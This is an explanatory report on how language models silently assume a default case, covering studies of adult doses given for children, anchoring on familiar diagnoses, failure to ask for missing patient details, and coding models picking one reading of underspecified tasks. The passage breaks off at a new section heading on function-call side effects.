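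*Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (Zolfaghari, 2026), a study of anxious parents, can't answer the question either. It put 300 questions about children's health to three open models, with a system prompt that told them never to prescribe "medications or dosages". An automatic scorer gave two of its 15 points to any answer that contained no dose. For a 10 kg child, "150 mg" and "1,000 mg" would both lose those two points.

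Most research on language models in paediatrics has been about topics other than dosing. AJMC's *LLMs Show Promise in Pediatric Care but Need More Safety, Efficacy Research* (2026) summarises a scoping review by Huang, Tse, Pageler and Bannett in *JAMA Network Open*. They found 40 studies, published between 2023 and mid-2025, that used language models on clinical text about children. Of these, 24 studied diagnosis and seven studied treatment planning. Only nine included children under 5, whose doses differ most from an adult's, and 24 didn't break down the children's ages.

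All but two of the 40 studies involved only children. The reviewers list this as a limitation because people more often use language models in settings that mix adults and children. It matters for silent defaults because a model is least likely to assume the patient is an adult when every test case is about a child. That assumption is more likely in a general chatbot, where most questions about doses probably concern adults.

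Researchers could test directly whether models give adult doses for children by asking for a dose of the same drug in three prompts. One would state the child's age and weight, one would omit both, and one would include a clue in a long message, such as that the patient starts nursery on Monday. The researchers would record whether each reply gives the adult dose, the child's dose or both, or asks for more information. When the prompt omits the age, an adult dose would count as a silent default only if the reply didn't say it was for adults.

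The patient's weight also affects how easy it is to recognise a mistake. A patient weighing 10 kg cannot be an adult, and the two possible doses are far apart. A patient weighing 45 kg could be a 13-year-old or a small adult, and the children's rule gives 675 mg, so a mistake would be harder to tell from a reasonable judgement.

### How often do people get children's doses wrong?

Doctors, nurses and pharmacists also make many mistakes with children's medicines. *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) combines 61 studies from 29 countries and regions. It estimates that 28% of prescriptions and 32% of administered doses involved at least one error, and that 54% of children in hospital experienced one. These figures cover every kind of medication error, not just wrong doses. Results also varied widely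 between studies, with one finding errors in 1.6% of prescriptions and another in 56%.

*Potential medication dosing errors in outpatient pediatrics* (2005), an American study, examined pharmacy records for 1,933 children who had received one of 22 common drugs. About 15% had a potential dosing error, with 8% potentially overdosed and 7% potentially underdosed. Potential overdoses were most common with painkillers, at 15%. Potential errors were no less common at the site where doctors prescribed electronically.

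Comparing these rates with the chatbots' scores doesn't show whether people or chatbots are safer. The human figures come from real prescriptions, most of which other staff had a chance to check, while the chatbots answered written test cases. The nurse comparison gave people and models the same questions, but it tested only arithmetic.

The 2005 study does give an idea of how large a good test would have to be. Among children under 35 kg, just over 1% received more than twice the recommended maximum dose. An adult dose of paracetamol for a 10 kg child would be an error of this kind. If a model made such errors 1% of the time, a test with nine questions would have only a 9% chance of catching at least one. The researchers would need about 300 questions for a 95% chance.

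## Do models notice other facts that make a patient unusual?

Language models often give the textbook answer for a patient who differs from the textbook case, even when the prompt states the difference. *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 misdiagnosed about a quarter of altered cases after getting the original right. It is less clear how many such errors come from a default, or how often they would happen in a real clinic. Models also tend to stop asking questions too early when a decisive detail is missing.

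### How a familiar case can mislead a model

Suppose a man with epilepsy collapses and his ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) is normal. A seizure is the obvious explanation, so his doctors might review his epilepsy medicine.

If his ECG showed complete heart block and nothing else changed, the likely cause would be his heart, and he would need urgent cardiac care and probably a pacemaker. In complete heart block, signals from the heart's upper chambers don't reach the lower ones. The heart can beat so slowly that the brain gets too little blood, which also makes people collapse.

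*Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* uses a patient like this to illustrate anchoring, in which a model still answers "seizure" because the case began with epilepsy. This would be an overridden-fact error. The ECG is strong enough evidence to outweigh the usual answer, as in the earlier odds example, but a model may give it too little weight. Psychologists call a similar habit in people the *Einstellung effect*, in which a familiar solution keeps someone from finding the right one.

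### Altered exam questions and ethics puzzles

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions written to provoke this effect. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which can cause bleeding in the brain, but the patient has no brain. On a question about a patient without a brain, GPT-4o still suggested a possible bleed inside the skull, citing an abnormal recording of brain activity.

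Five physicians averaged 66%. The best model scores, averaged over 15 runs, were 52% for DeepSeek-R1, 50% each for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 48% for o1. Most other models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Llama and Mistral, scored below 50%. All of these models are now old.

The physicians' score suggests that some questions were hard or debatable, and on 20 questions, most of the physicians were wrong. Kim and colleagues argue that a model would answer flawed questions inconsistently, whereas DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of the 20 and consistently wrong on eight. But a good model would also look consistently wrong if the answer key were mistaken. Kim and colleagues did inspect the questions that both DeepSeek-R1 and the physicians missed, and found no systematic flaw.

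*Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (Soffer, Sorin, Nadkarni and Klang, 2025) tested several commercial models on altered versions of well-known puzzles and ethics cases. Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group where some of the researchers work, describes an example based on a classic riddle. In the original, a boy is hurt in a car crash with his father, and the surgeon, who is his mother, says, "I can't operate on this boy—he's my son!" The altered version states that the surgeon is the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

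The other example is closer to medical practice. In the familiar case, parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life, and doctors must decide whether to overrule them. In the altered version, the parents have agreed to the transfusion, but many models still recommended overriding a refusal that the parents had not made. Mount Sinai's announcement gives no failure rates or human comparison, so these examples show that the error occurs but not how often.

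In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the answer options instead of the patient. They replaced the correct option in 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical exam benchmark, with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the results, and they kept 68 questions for which the new option was correct. They then asked six models to reason step by step through both versions of each question.

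| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

Accuracy fell least for the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that models rely on familiar patterns instead of reasoning. They may be right, but a wrong answer doesn't show that the model assumed a more typical patient, because the patient is the same in both versions. The model may have avoided "none of the other answers" or chosen the best treatment still on the list. Doctors might do the same, but the study didn't test any.

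### Newer models and more ordinary patients

Tests from 2026 use more patients, and more plausible ones. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair has an original case and a nearly identical altered one, in which evidence for a competing diagnosis replaces the evidence for the original diagnosis. One pair changes a past collapsed lung to a past blood clot in a deep vein. In a patient with sudden chest pain and breathlessness, the first history suggests another collapsed lung, and the second suggests that a clot has travelled to the lungs.

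The table shows how often three models got the original case right and how they handled the altered case in those pairs. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Original case right | Then switched correctly | Then kept the old diagnosis | Then gave another wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
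| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |

Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1% of them valid. But Chen and colleagues kept only cases in which the correct diagnosis and its main rival were almost equally probable in the source data, within half a percent. The models' low scores on the originals probably reflect this selection, and the error rates are weak evidence of how models perform on clear-cut cases.

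The selection also makes it harder to attribute the errors to how common a disease is, because neither diagnosis was much more likely than the other beforehand. Chen and colleagues do report frequent errors on diseases such as early HIV infection, which is easy to confuse with flu. They also claim that stronger models are more prone to the effect.

MamaBench suggests the opposite. Adewuyi and colleagues had three clinicians write 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children, in the words a patient or parent might use. One case begins with a 10-day-old baby, delivered by a traditional birth attendant, who refuses to eat. The second case in each pair changes as few details of the first as possible to make a different diagnosis correct. Among pairs whose original case the model got right, GLM-5 failed 50.4% of the altered cases, Kimi K2.5 40.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 25.8% and GPT-5.4 25.6%. Models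 that did better on the original cases generally had lower failure rates.

These rates count any wrong diagnosis as a failure, not only a return to the original answer. More detailed counts for GPT-4o, which could look up medical references, suggest that many of the failures were not returns. It failed 61 of the 155 altered cases whose originals it had got right (39%), and 26 of the 62 whose originals it had got wrong (42%). If GPT-4o had been repeating its original diagnosis, it should have failed more often where that diagnosis was right. Some effect could still be hidden, because a model that knows a subject well should do better on both the original and the altered case. But most of these failures may have happened just because the altered cases were hard.

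### A default, weak knowledge or a misread question?

The wrong answer is often the best clue to why a model failed. If a model diagnoses the original case correctly and then gives the same diagnosis for the altered case, it has probably defaulted to the familiar answer. If it gives a different wrong diagnosis, weak medical knowledge is more likely. By this measure, about half of GPT-5's responses in the MedEinst table look like defaults and a fifth look like other errors.

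The transfusion case is the clearest example of a default assumption, because it takes no medical knowledge to see that parents who have agreed are not refusing. The models that overrode a refusal may have misread the question, but if so, they mistook it for the familiar version in which the parents refuse.

One of o1's errors in mARC-QA combines a familiar response with a false medical claim. A blood pressure reading came from an amputated limb, and o1 suggested checking it again, which is the usual response to a doubtful reading. This led it to claim, falsely, that special cuffs can measure blood pressure on the forehead.

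Chen and colleagues also examined the reasoning behind GPT-5's errors. In just over 35% of them, GPT-5 ignored the decisive symptoms. In 43%, it acknowledged the symptoms but did not analyse them enough, and in 22% it explained them away to defend the wrong diagnosis. (The paper describes the last two figures as shares of only the errors that acknowledged the symptoms, but all three add up to 100%, which suggests they are shares of all the errors.) A reminder to read carefully might help with the first group but probably not with the last, because in those cases GPT-5 had already considered the symptoms and dismissed them.

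*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) found that models repeatedly failed four kinds of clinical inference even when they had the relevant background knowledge. A good paired test would therefore also ask two easy questions, what the altered fact was and what it means medically. If a model answers both correctly but still gives the original diagnosis, it probably neither misread the case nor lacked the medical knowledge.

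The altered fact also has to affect the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked models to alter a case so that a different answer became correct. Changing a patient's weight to 100 kg raised the first dose of heparin, a blood thinner, from 1,500 to 3,000 units. Changing a 24-year-old man to a woman in a question about bowel disease correctly left the answer the same.

### When the decisive detail is missing

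Real patients also leave out relevant facts. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to take for back pain, and it suggests ibuprofen, which suits many adults. But a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant should normally avoid ibuprofen because it can harm the baby's kidneys and circulation. Ibuprofen can also worsen kidney disease, and it raises the risk of bleeding in people who take the blood thinner warfarin. If the chatbot neither asks about these conditions nor mentions them, it has assumed that none applies.

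The patient's country matters too, because guidelines and drug names differ. Paracetamol is called acetaminophen in the United States, which can confuse people, but a brand name that refers to different drugs in different countries is more dangerous. Flomax treats an enlarged prostate in the United States, but in Italy the name has been used for an anti-inflammatory drug. A model that assumes the American meaning could describe the wrong medicine to an Italian patient.

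In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested whether models request the information they need. The researchers wrote 20 difficult blood cancer cases and gave 32 models only the opening details of each. The models could request test results and other information, one item at a time, over three rounds. After each round, they had to give a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

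Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, when genetic results that determine treatment became available. Some requested only one or two items before answering.

Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a failure to seek information, not a lack of medical knowledge. Models that obtained more of the information did score higher (a correlation of 0.69), but medical knowledge could explain part of this, because a model with more of it is also better at choosing what to request. Giving the same models all the information at the start would separate the two explanations. The setting also gave the models an advantage that a chatbot answering a one-line question lacks, because it indicated that they could request more data.

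The results don't show how often models fail to ask specifically about pregnancy, kidney function or other medicines. The insulin questions in the previous section come closer to measuring this, because they left out a single fact that mattered for safety.

### How HealthBench scores asking for context

HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, measures this behaviour more broadly. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each with a list of criteria written by physicians. One of its seven themes is context-seeking, which covers whether a model notices that important details are missing and asks for them. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the score for a reply is:

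score = points earned ÷ total of all positive points available

A negative result counts as zero. Suppose the ibuprofen question had three criteria, with invented values: +8 for asking about pregnancy, kidney disease and other medicines, +4 for giving the correct ordinary dose, and −6 for recommending ibuprofen without any caution.

| Reply | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the dose only | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0 |
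| Gives the dose and says who should not take it | 4 | 0.33 |
| Gives the dose and asks about all three | 12 | 1 |

The second reply might be as safe as the third, and it saves the user a step, but these criteria give credit only for asking a question. According to *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026), HealthBench's own appendix allows a model either to ask for a missing fact or to explain the different scenarios when the need for emergency care depends on that fact. The need for emergency care depended on a missing fact in 180 of the 453 emergency-themed conversations that physicians placed clearly in one category.

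*JADE* (2026) notes that judging when a model should ask for more information is partly subjective. Asking can also be pointless, as when one HealthBench user demands a final answer on the cause of a headache and refuses to say more.

The benchmark itself makes assumptions about where users live. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) reviewed all 5,000 scenarios for use in Japan and found that many would work unchanged, such as one about vaccinations before travel. But a criterion for grading replies to a suicidal user might require an American or Russian hotline number, so a reply with the right Japanese number would lose points.

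Ravichandran and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 0.46 on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.42 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.40. These scores cover all the benchmark's themes, so they don't show whether newer models ask better questions. Ravichandran and colleagues work for Synduct, which sells the medical assistant DR. INFO. They report that DR. INFO scored 0.68 overall, with 0.62 on criteria about context and 0.73 on accuracy.

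In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians compared replies from several models with replies that other physicians had written with unlimited time and Internet access, but no AI. They found that GPT-5.5 Instant failed less often than older models or the physician writers to ask for needed context or to adapt its advice to local healthcare. OpenAI gives no rates for either failure, and it was evaluating its own product. Physicians may also ask fewer questions in a single written reply than they would in person.

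### Are the altered cases just trick questions?

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet patients like those in mARC-QA, and that they have not yet shown that the questions specifically measure the Einstellung effect. The surgeon riddle resembles a real consultation even less. A score of 52% on such questions is not an error rate for ordinary patients.

But a past blood clot is an ordinary fact about a patient, and models also failed many of the more realistic cases in MedEinst and MamaBench. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the size of the failure rates than on whether models make these mistakes. How much the mistakes matter depends on how common such patients are. If one patient in 20 had a detail that overturned the usual diagnosis, and a model missed it 26% of the time, it would make this mistake in about 1.3% of consultations.

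Evidence from real care is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite a large study in which models gave poor recommendations for real emergency-room visits. Ravichandran and colleagues cite a trial by OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic company, in which clinicians who used an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

The Penda result shows that a model can improve care overall even if it sometimes assumes the usual case. But the clinicians had examined the patients and could reject advice that didn't fit. Someone using a chatbot without a clinician may not know that being pregnant or taking a blood thinner changes the answer.

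## What do coding models do when a specification leaves a choice open?

Coding models usually pick one reading of an unclear specification and write code for it without mentioning the others. They often pick the same reading every time. In one set of tests, three models repeatedly wrote programs with the same wrong behaviour for 23% to 55% of underspecified tasks. It is less clear how many of these mistakes were avoidable, because some tests require a choice that no programmer could have guessed.

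### The largest value in a mixed list

Task 294 in MBPP, the set of short exercises mentioned earlier, is to find the maximum value in a heterogeneous list, which can mix integers, decimals and text. Python's built-in `max` function fails on a list such as `["pear", 3, 4.7, 4]` because it can't compare text with numbers. The programmer therefore has to decide which items count. The answer is 4.7 if all the numbers count, but 4 if only the integers do.

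Richter and Papadakis report in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, but the benchmark's tests required the largest integer.

"Largest number" is arguably the more natural reading, since 4.7 is in the list and greater than 4. But a developer might want only integers if, for example, the integers are stock counts and the decimals are prices. Both programs fit the description, so only someone who knows what the function is for can tell which is wrong. By this report's definition, the model made a missing-fact error.

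### How to detect semantic collapse

Richter and Papadakis call a semantic collapse *benign* if the programs' shared behaviour is what the developer intended and *detrimental* if it is not. They detect collapse as follows:

1. The model writes a program from the task description.
2. Software runs the program on a set of test inputs and compares the outputs with those of the model's earlier programs.
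3. If any output differs, the model has produced two readings. The procedure stops and records no collapse.
4. If all the outputs match, the model writes another program, up to a limit of k programs.

The task counts as collapsed if all k programs behave the same way. The collapse is detrimental if none of the programs passes the benchmark's tests. Without those tests, a benign collapse is indistinguishable from a detrimental one.

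The main experiments generated at most ten programs per task at a temperature of 0.8. Ten matching programs don't prove that a model always follows the same reading of a task. If each program has probability ε of following a different reading, the chance that all k programs follow the usual one is (1 − ε)^k. For ε = 26% and k = 10, that is about 5%. A 95% chance of seeing a reading that appears 1% of the time requires about 300 programs per task. Richter and Papadakis estimate that generating that many would cost $391 for the MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten per task.

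On ambiguous MBPP tasks, raising the limit from 10 to 25 cut the share of collapsed tasks from 73.0% to 23.8% for Qwen3-32B, but by only six or seven percentage points for the other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini.

### How often do models agree on the wrong program?

Richter and Papadakis compared the original tasks in three benchmarks with versions that other researchers had made unclear. Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, wrote an ambiguous, an incomplete and a contradictory version of each MBPP task. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, wrote the altered versions of HumanEval, a set of hand-written Python problems, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems.

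The table shows how often the three models had a detrimental collapse on the original tasks and how the rate changed on the altered ones.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Rate on original tasks | Rate on altered tasks, relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 378 | 10–16% | 1.45 to 5.53 times as high |
| HumanEval | 164 | over 3% | 1.07 to 3.67 times as high |
| LiveCodeBench | 182 | 18–32% | 0.92 to 1.00 times as high |

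For MBPP, the rate on altered tasks was 23% to 55%. Elsewhere, the paper gives the rate on the original tasks as 10–11%, but 10–16% fits its other figures better. A rate of at least 23% on altered tasks can be 1.45 times the original rate only if the original rate was about 16%.

The 23–55% range combines different problems. GPT-4.1-mini had a detrimental collapse on 11.1% of the original MBPP tasks, 23.0% of the ambiguous ones, 32.3% of the incomplete ones and 49.7% of the contradictory ones. The incomplete tasks most closely match a missing-fact error. No program can satisfy every part of a contradictory description, and a program passes the tests only if it behaves as the original author wanted.

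### Why did LiveCodeBench hardly change?

LiveCodeBench problems often contain the same information in several places, so deleting it from one place may not matter. In one problem, the program must find the smallest sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. Akli and colleagues deleted the words "distinct positive" but left an example in which n is 5, k is 4 and the answer is 18. If the integers could be negative, there would be no smallest sum, and if they could repeat, five ones would give a sum of 5. A careful reader can recover both missing words from the example.

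The benchmark's high failure rate probably has more to do with the problems' difficulty. On its first attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 31% of the original problems, which had full descriptions, and 28.5% of the altered ones. A model that doesn't find the right method can write the same wrong program ten times, so the 18–32% rate is weak evidence about silent defaults.

Difficulty may also explain some, but not all, of the failures on the original MBPP tasks. Richter and Papadakis list 12 of these tasks as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, including task 294.

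### What clarifying questions fixed

Richter and Papadakis then simulated conversations between GPT-4.1-mini and a developer. The model wrote up to ten programs. If their behaviour differed, it wrote a question about the difference, and a second language model that had access to the intended behaviour answered. The first model then wrote new programs from the updated description. The conversation ended once all the programs behaved the same way.

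| Altered tasks | Solved without questions | Solved after questions | Solved with the original description | Wrong program, no question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% | 23.0% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% | 32.3% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% | 49.7% |
| HumanEval | 71.4% | 82.9% | 84.1% | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% | 31.9% |

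When it could ask questions, the model solved nearly as many HumanEval tasks as it had with the original descriptions, but on ambiguous and incomplete MBPP tasks its success rate was still 24.5 percentage points lower. In about two-thirds of the remaining failures on the incomplete tasks, the model asked nothing because its programs all behaved in the same wrong way.

When the model did generate a question, it could be about the wrong thing. If every program for task 294 returns the largest number, but some return nothing for an empty list and others report an error, the question will be about empty lists. The developer's answer won't reveal that the function should ignore decimals.

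The paper also reports that detrimental collapse rose from 23.0% to 48.7% on the ambiguous tasks during these conversations. A conversation ended only when the programs agreed, so by the end every task that the model still got wrong counted as a detrimental collapse. The increase therefore doesn't mean that questions made the programs worse.

### Ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory descriptions

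Larbi and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the unclear descriptions of MBPP and HumanEval tasks. Five researchers checked whether each description seemed realistic and had the intended flaw, and the team corrected those that failed. One MBPP task is to calculate the volume of a triangular prism. When the incomplete version left out "triangular", the model wrote a function that takes the area of the base as an input. This is reasonable for a prism of unknown shape, but it fails the tests.

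The study tested seven models, all now old. On HumanEval, GPT-4 solved 73.8% of the original tasks, 45.1% of the incomplete ones, 34.8% of the ambiguous ones and 6.7% of the contradictory ones. Qwen2.5-32B solved 86.0%, 61.1%, 56.1% and 8.5%, in the same order.

A developer who checks only that the program runs would miss most of these failures. With incomplete descriptions, 98% of GPT-4's HumanEval programs ran without crashing, but 53.7% ran and gave at least one wrong result, up from 24.4% with the original descriptions.

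Larbi and colleagues also asked the models to classify 300 original and 300 altered descriptions as clear or unclear. The best Matthews correlation coefficient on either benchmark was 0.47, where 1 is perfect classification and 0 is guessing. This score may understate the models' ability, because the test counted every original description as clear. Akli and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of benchmark descriptions contain ambiguity that could be repaired. For example, a model that correctly called task 294 unclear would have lost credit.

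### Hidden requirements in DevIntent

In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) measured how often code passes a visible test but breaks a requirement that the developer left out. They removed some requirements from the description of each of 49 HumanEval problems and turned those requirements into hidden tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 received the shortened description and one visible test, and wrote five solutions to each problem.

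For each problem, the *intent violation rate* is the share of solutions that fail a hidden test among those that pass the visible one. The average was 54.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63.5% for GPT-4.1. With so few problems, the difference between the models could easily be due to chance.

The models were also very consistent within each problem. On 45 of the 47 problems included in Claude Sonnet 4.6's score, the solutions that passed the visible test either all met the hidden requirements or all failed to meet them. The same was true for GPT-4.1 on 42 of 46 problems.

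Whether the models met a hidden requirement depended heavily on the task. One problem's description was "Return the unique elements in a list", and the hidden requirement was to sort them in ascending order. Every solution that passed the visible test failed this requirement. Another problem was to find the prime factors of a number, with the same hidden requirement, and all the solutions met it. The usual method divides by the smallest primes first, so the factors come out in order anyway.

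Some hidden requirements were close to impossible to guess. In one problem, the models had to sort a list, and the visible test showed an ascending result, but the hidden rule was to sort in descending order if the sum of the first and last numbers was even. In another, the program had to swap upper and lower case, but reverse the text if it contained no letters. A human programmer with the same description would almost certainly fail both.

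The 54.5% and 63.5% rates depend on which requirements the researchers chose to hide, so they don't measure how careless the models are. Haing and colleagues also didn't test human programmers for comparison, and one person decided what each developer had intended. Still, the results show that passing a visible test is weak evidence that a program does what the developer wanted.

### Can a model list its own assumptions?

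In *How Does ChatGPT Make Assumptions When Creating Erroneous Programs* (2025), Jahan and Wang asked a model to name up to three further pieces of information that would help with each HumanEval task, state what it currently assumed about them, and write the code. The model is GPT-4o in the abstract but the smaller GPT-4o mini in the description of the method.

The model failed 17 of the 164 tasks. Jahan and Wang compared each failed program with the model's list:

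| Cause of the failure | Tasks |
|---|---|
| A wrong assumption on the list | 4 |
| A wrong assumption missing from the list | 3 |
| A correct assumption that the code violated | 5 |
| Another programming error | 5 |

One task was to sort integers by the sum of their digits. The model listed its assumption that minus signs don't count, but the tests count them. A developer who read the list could have corrected this before using the code. In another task, the model had to return the even digits between two numbers. It missed that "digits" meant only the numbers from 0 to 9, and none of the assumptions it listed revealed the mistake.

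According to the abstract, 71% of the failures relate to assumptions that were wrong or wrongly implemented. That figure includes the five failures in which the model's assumption was correct but its code implemented it wrongly. In one of these, a Fibonacci function, the model correctly assumed that the sequence starts with 0 and 1, but its code treated position 0 as an error. Wrong assumptions caused only seven of the 17 failures, or 41%.

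Jahan and Wang examined only failed programs, so their results don't show how often a listed assumption is right. The sample is also tiny, but four of the seven wrong assumptions appeared on the list, which suggests that a model can sometimes disclose the assumption that will cause an error.

### When removing a requirement helps

Leaving something out of a specification can also make a model more accurate, but it lowered average accuracy in tests by Akli and colleagues. They tested ten models on HumanEval and 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, and deleted a single constraint in one version of each problem. The deletion reduced the share of problems solved by an average of 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval but only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench.

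The small net change on LiveCodeBench is the result of larger changes in both directions. After the deletions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 69 problems that it had previously solved, but solved 54 that it had previously failed. On HumanEval, the corresponding numbers were 19 and three.

One of the contest problems shows what may have happened. The task is to find the shortest route that visits every city in a road network with no loops. The route doesn't have to return to the start. The traveller uses the roads along one path once and every other road twice, so the route is shortest when that path is the longest in the network. The answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the length of that path, which is 18 − 7 = 11 in the example supplied with the problem.

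The original description included a limit on the length of each road, and the model subtracted only the longest single road, giving 18 − 4 = 14. Without the limit, it used the correct method. Akli and colleagues believe the limit, together with a warning about very large numbers, triggered a familiar shortcut that doesn't work here. This resembles the Einstellung effect in the medical tests.

Claude Sonnet 4 newly solved 54 problems after a line was deleted from each. On a read-through, the deleted line seemed to have made the model read the input in the wrong format in 21 of them and to have suggested the wrong algorithm in 19.

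These explanations are plausible but uncertain, because each model answered each version only once. A small change of wording can change the result on a borderline problem in either direction, regardless of what the words mean. Akli and colleagues argue that the improvements weren't due to chance because some problems improved in several models, but the numbers don't support this well. Based on the published counts, about 31 problems would have improved in two or more models if each model's improvements had fallen on random problems, and Akli and colleagues found 27. In a separate test, they made the wording vaguer without removing any constraint, and 69 problems improved in at least two models, compared with about 58 expected by chance.

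Even if the explanations are right, they don't show that developers should leave out decisive facts. The correct route in the example is the same with or without the limit on road lengths, so deleting the limit removed a distracting detail, whereas the HumanEval deletions often removed something the model needed.

### Python and popular libraries

Developers often don't specify which programming language or libraries (packages of ready-made code) to use. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested what eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, choose in that case.

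In one experiment, each model wrote the initial code for five projects, 100 times per project. Python is usually a poor choice for these projects, such as a low-latency trading platform, because speed or control over memory matters. The models used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety.

The trading request doesn't name a language, but "low-latency" is a strong reason to avoid Python. Choosing it anyway is closer to an overridden-fact error than a missing-fact error. The choice can still be reasonable, since a team might build a first version in Python and rewrite the slow parts later.

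Twist and colleagues also asked the models to rank the best languages and libraries for the same projects. These rankings only weakly matched what the models used in their code.

The models had a similarly strong preference for popular libraries. Each of the eight models used SQLAlchemy, a popular Python library, in 99% or 100% of its answers to an open-ended request for a database project. On 525 smaller tasks, each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. Models used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it.

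An unneeded library is usually a smaller problem than a wrong result. It makes a program larger and gives the developer another package to keep up to date, but the output can still be correct. The prompt for the smaller tasks also told the models to use an external library, which may have encouraged them to add NumPy, but Twist and colleagues found similar preferences when they varied this instruction.

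These preferences may change between releases. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study, cites evidence that the coding agent Claude Code recommends different libraries when a release introduces a new model. A developer who doesn't specify a library could therefore get a different one after an update.

### Time zones, currencies and text encodings

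Short programs also contain many smaller defaults. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) collected 676 unstated assumptions in code for 180 ambiguous tasks, an average of 3.8 per task. It counted a choice only if a different one would also have fit the request but changed the program's behavior.

Assumptions about the input, such as its format or text encoding, appeared in 86% of the tasks, and assumptions about how to handle errors appeared in 81%. Security assumptions appeared in only 3%, but they can be more serious. In one example, code for a login system protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break easily. The code would still pass a test that checks only whether users can log in.

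Many such defaults work on the developer's computer and fail elsewhere:

- **Time zone.** A programmer in London asks for code that sends a reminder at 9 am, and the code uses the server's clock, which runs on Coordinated Universal Time. The reminder arrives on time in winter. In summer, London is an hour ahead, so it arrives at 10 am.
- **Currency.** Some payment services require amounts in a currency's smallest unit. Code that multiplies every price by 100 is right for dollars and pounds, but the yen has no smaller unit in use, so a ¥500 purchase becomes ¥50,000.
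- **Text encoding.** A text encoding is a rule for storing characters as numbers. If a program reads a file saved in the common UTF-8 encoding as if it were in an older Windows encoding, "café" becomes "cafÃ©".
- **Library version.** Older versions of pandas, a data-analysis library, let programmers add rows to a table with `append`. Version 2.0 removed this method, so code written for the old version stops with an error.

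The library error is the easiest to notice because the program crashes. The time-zone error could go undetected for months, especially if the developer tests the code in winter.

The time-zone mistake is a missing-fact error if the model sees only the request, but an overridden-fact error if it has also read a settings file that sets the time zone to London.

### Does existing code change the default?

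Coding agents can read a project's files before adding to it, and may copy the choices already made there. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. The agents wrote code for a web service whose specification left six small choices open, such as whether to store identifiers as integers and how to name the fields in a response.

With no existing code to follow, all four agents had the same default for each choice and used it almost every time. But when all six existing endpoints (the addresses through which other programs use the service) did the opposite, the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs.

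This is one of the clearest cases of models giving up a strong default because of the context they were given. The conditions were favourable, though, since six consistent examples are much harder to overlook than one line in a settings file. The choices were also mostly about style, where copying the surrounding code is nearly always right. An agent that copies existing code this reliably could also copy mistakes in that code, such as a reminder that uses the wrong time zone.

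## How do models miss side effects in function calls?

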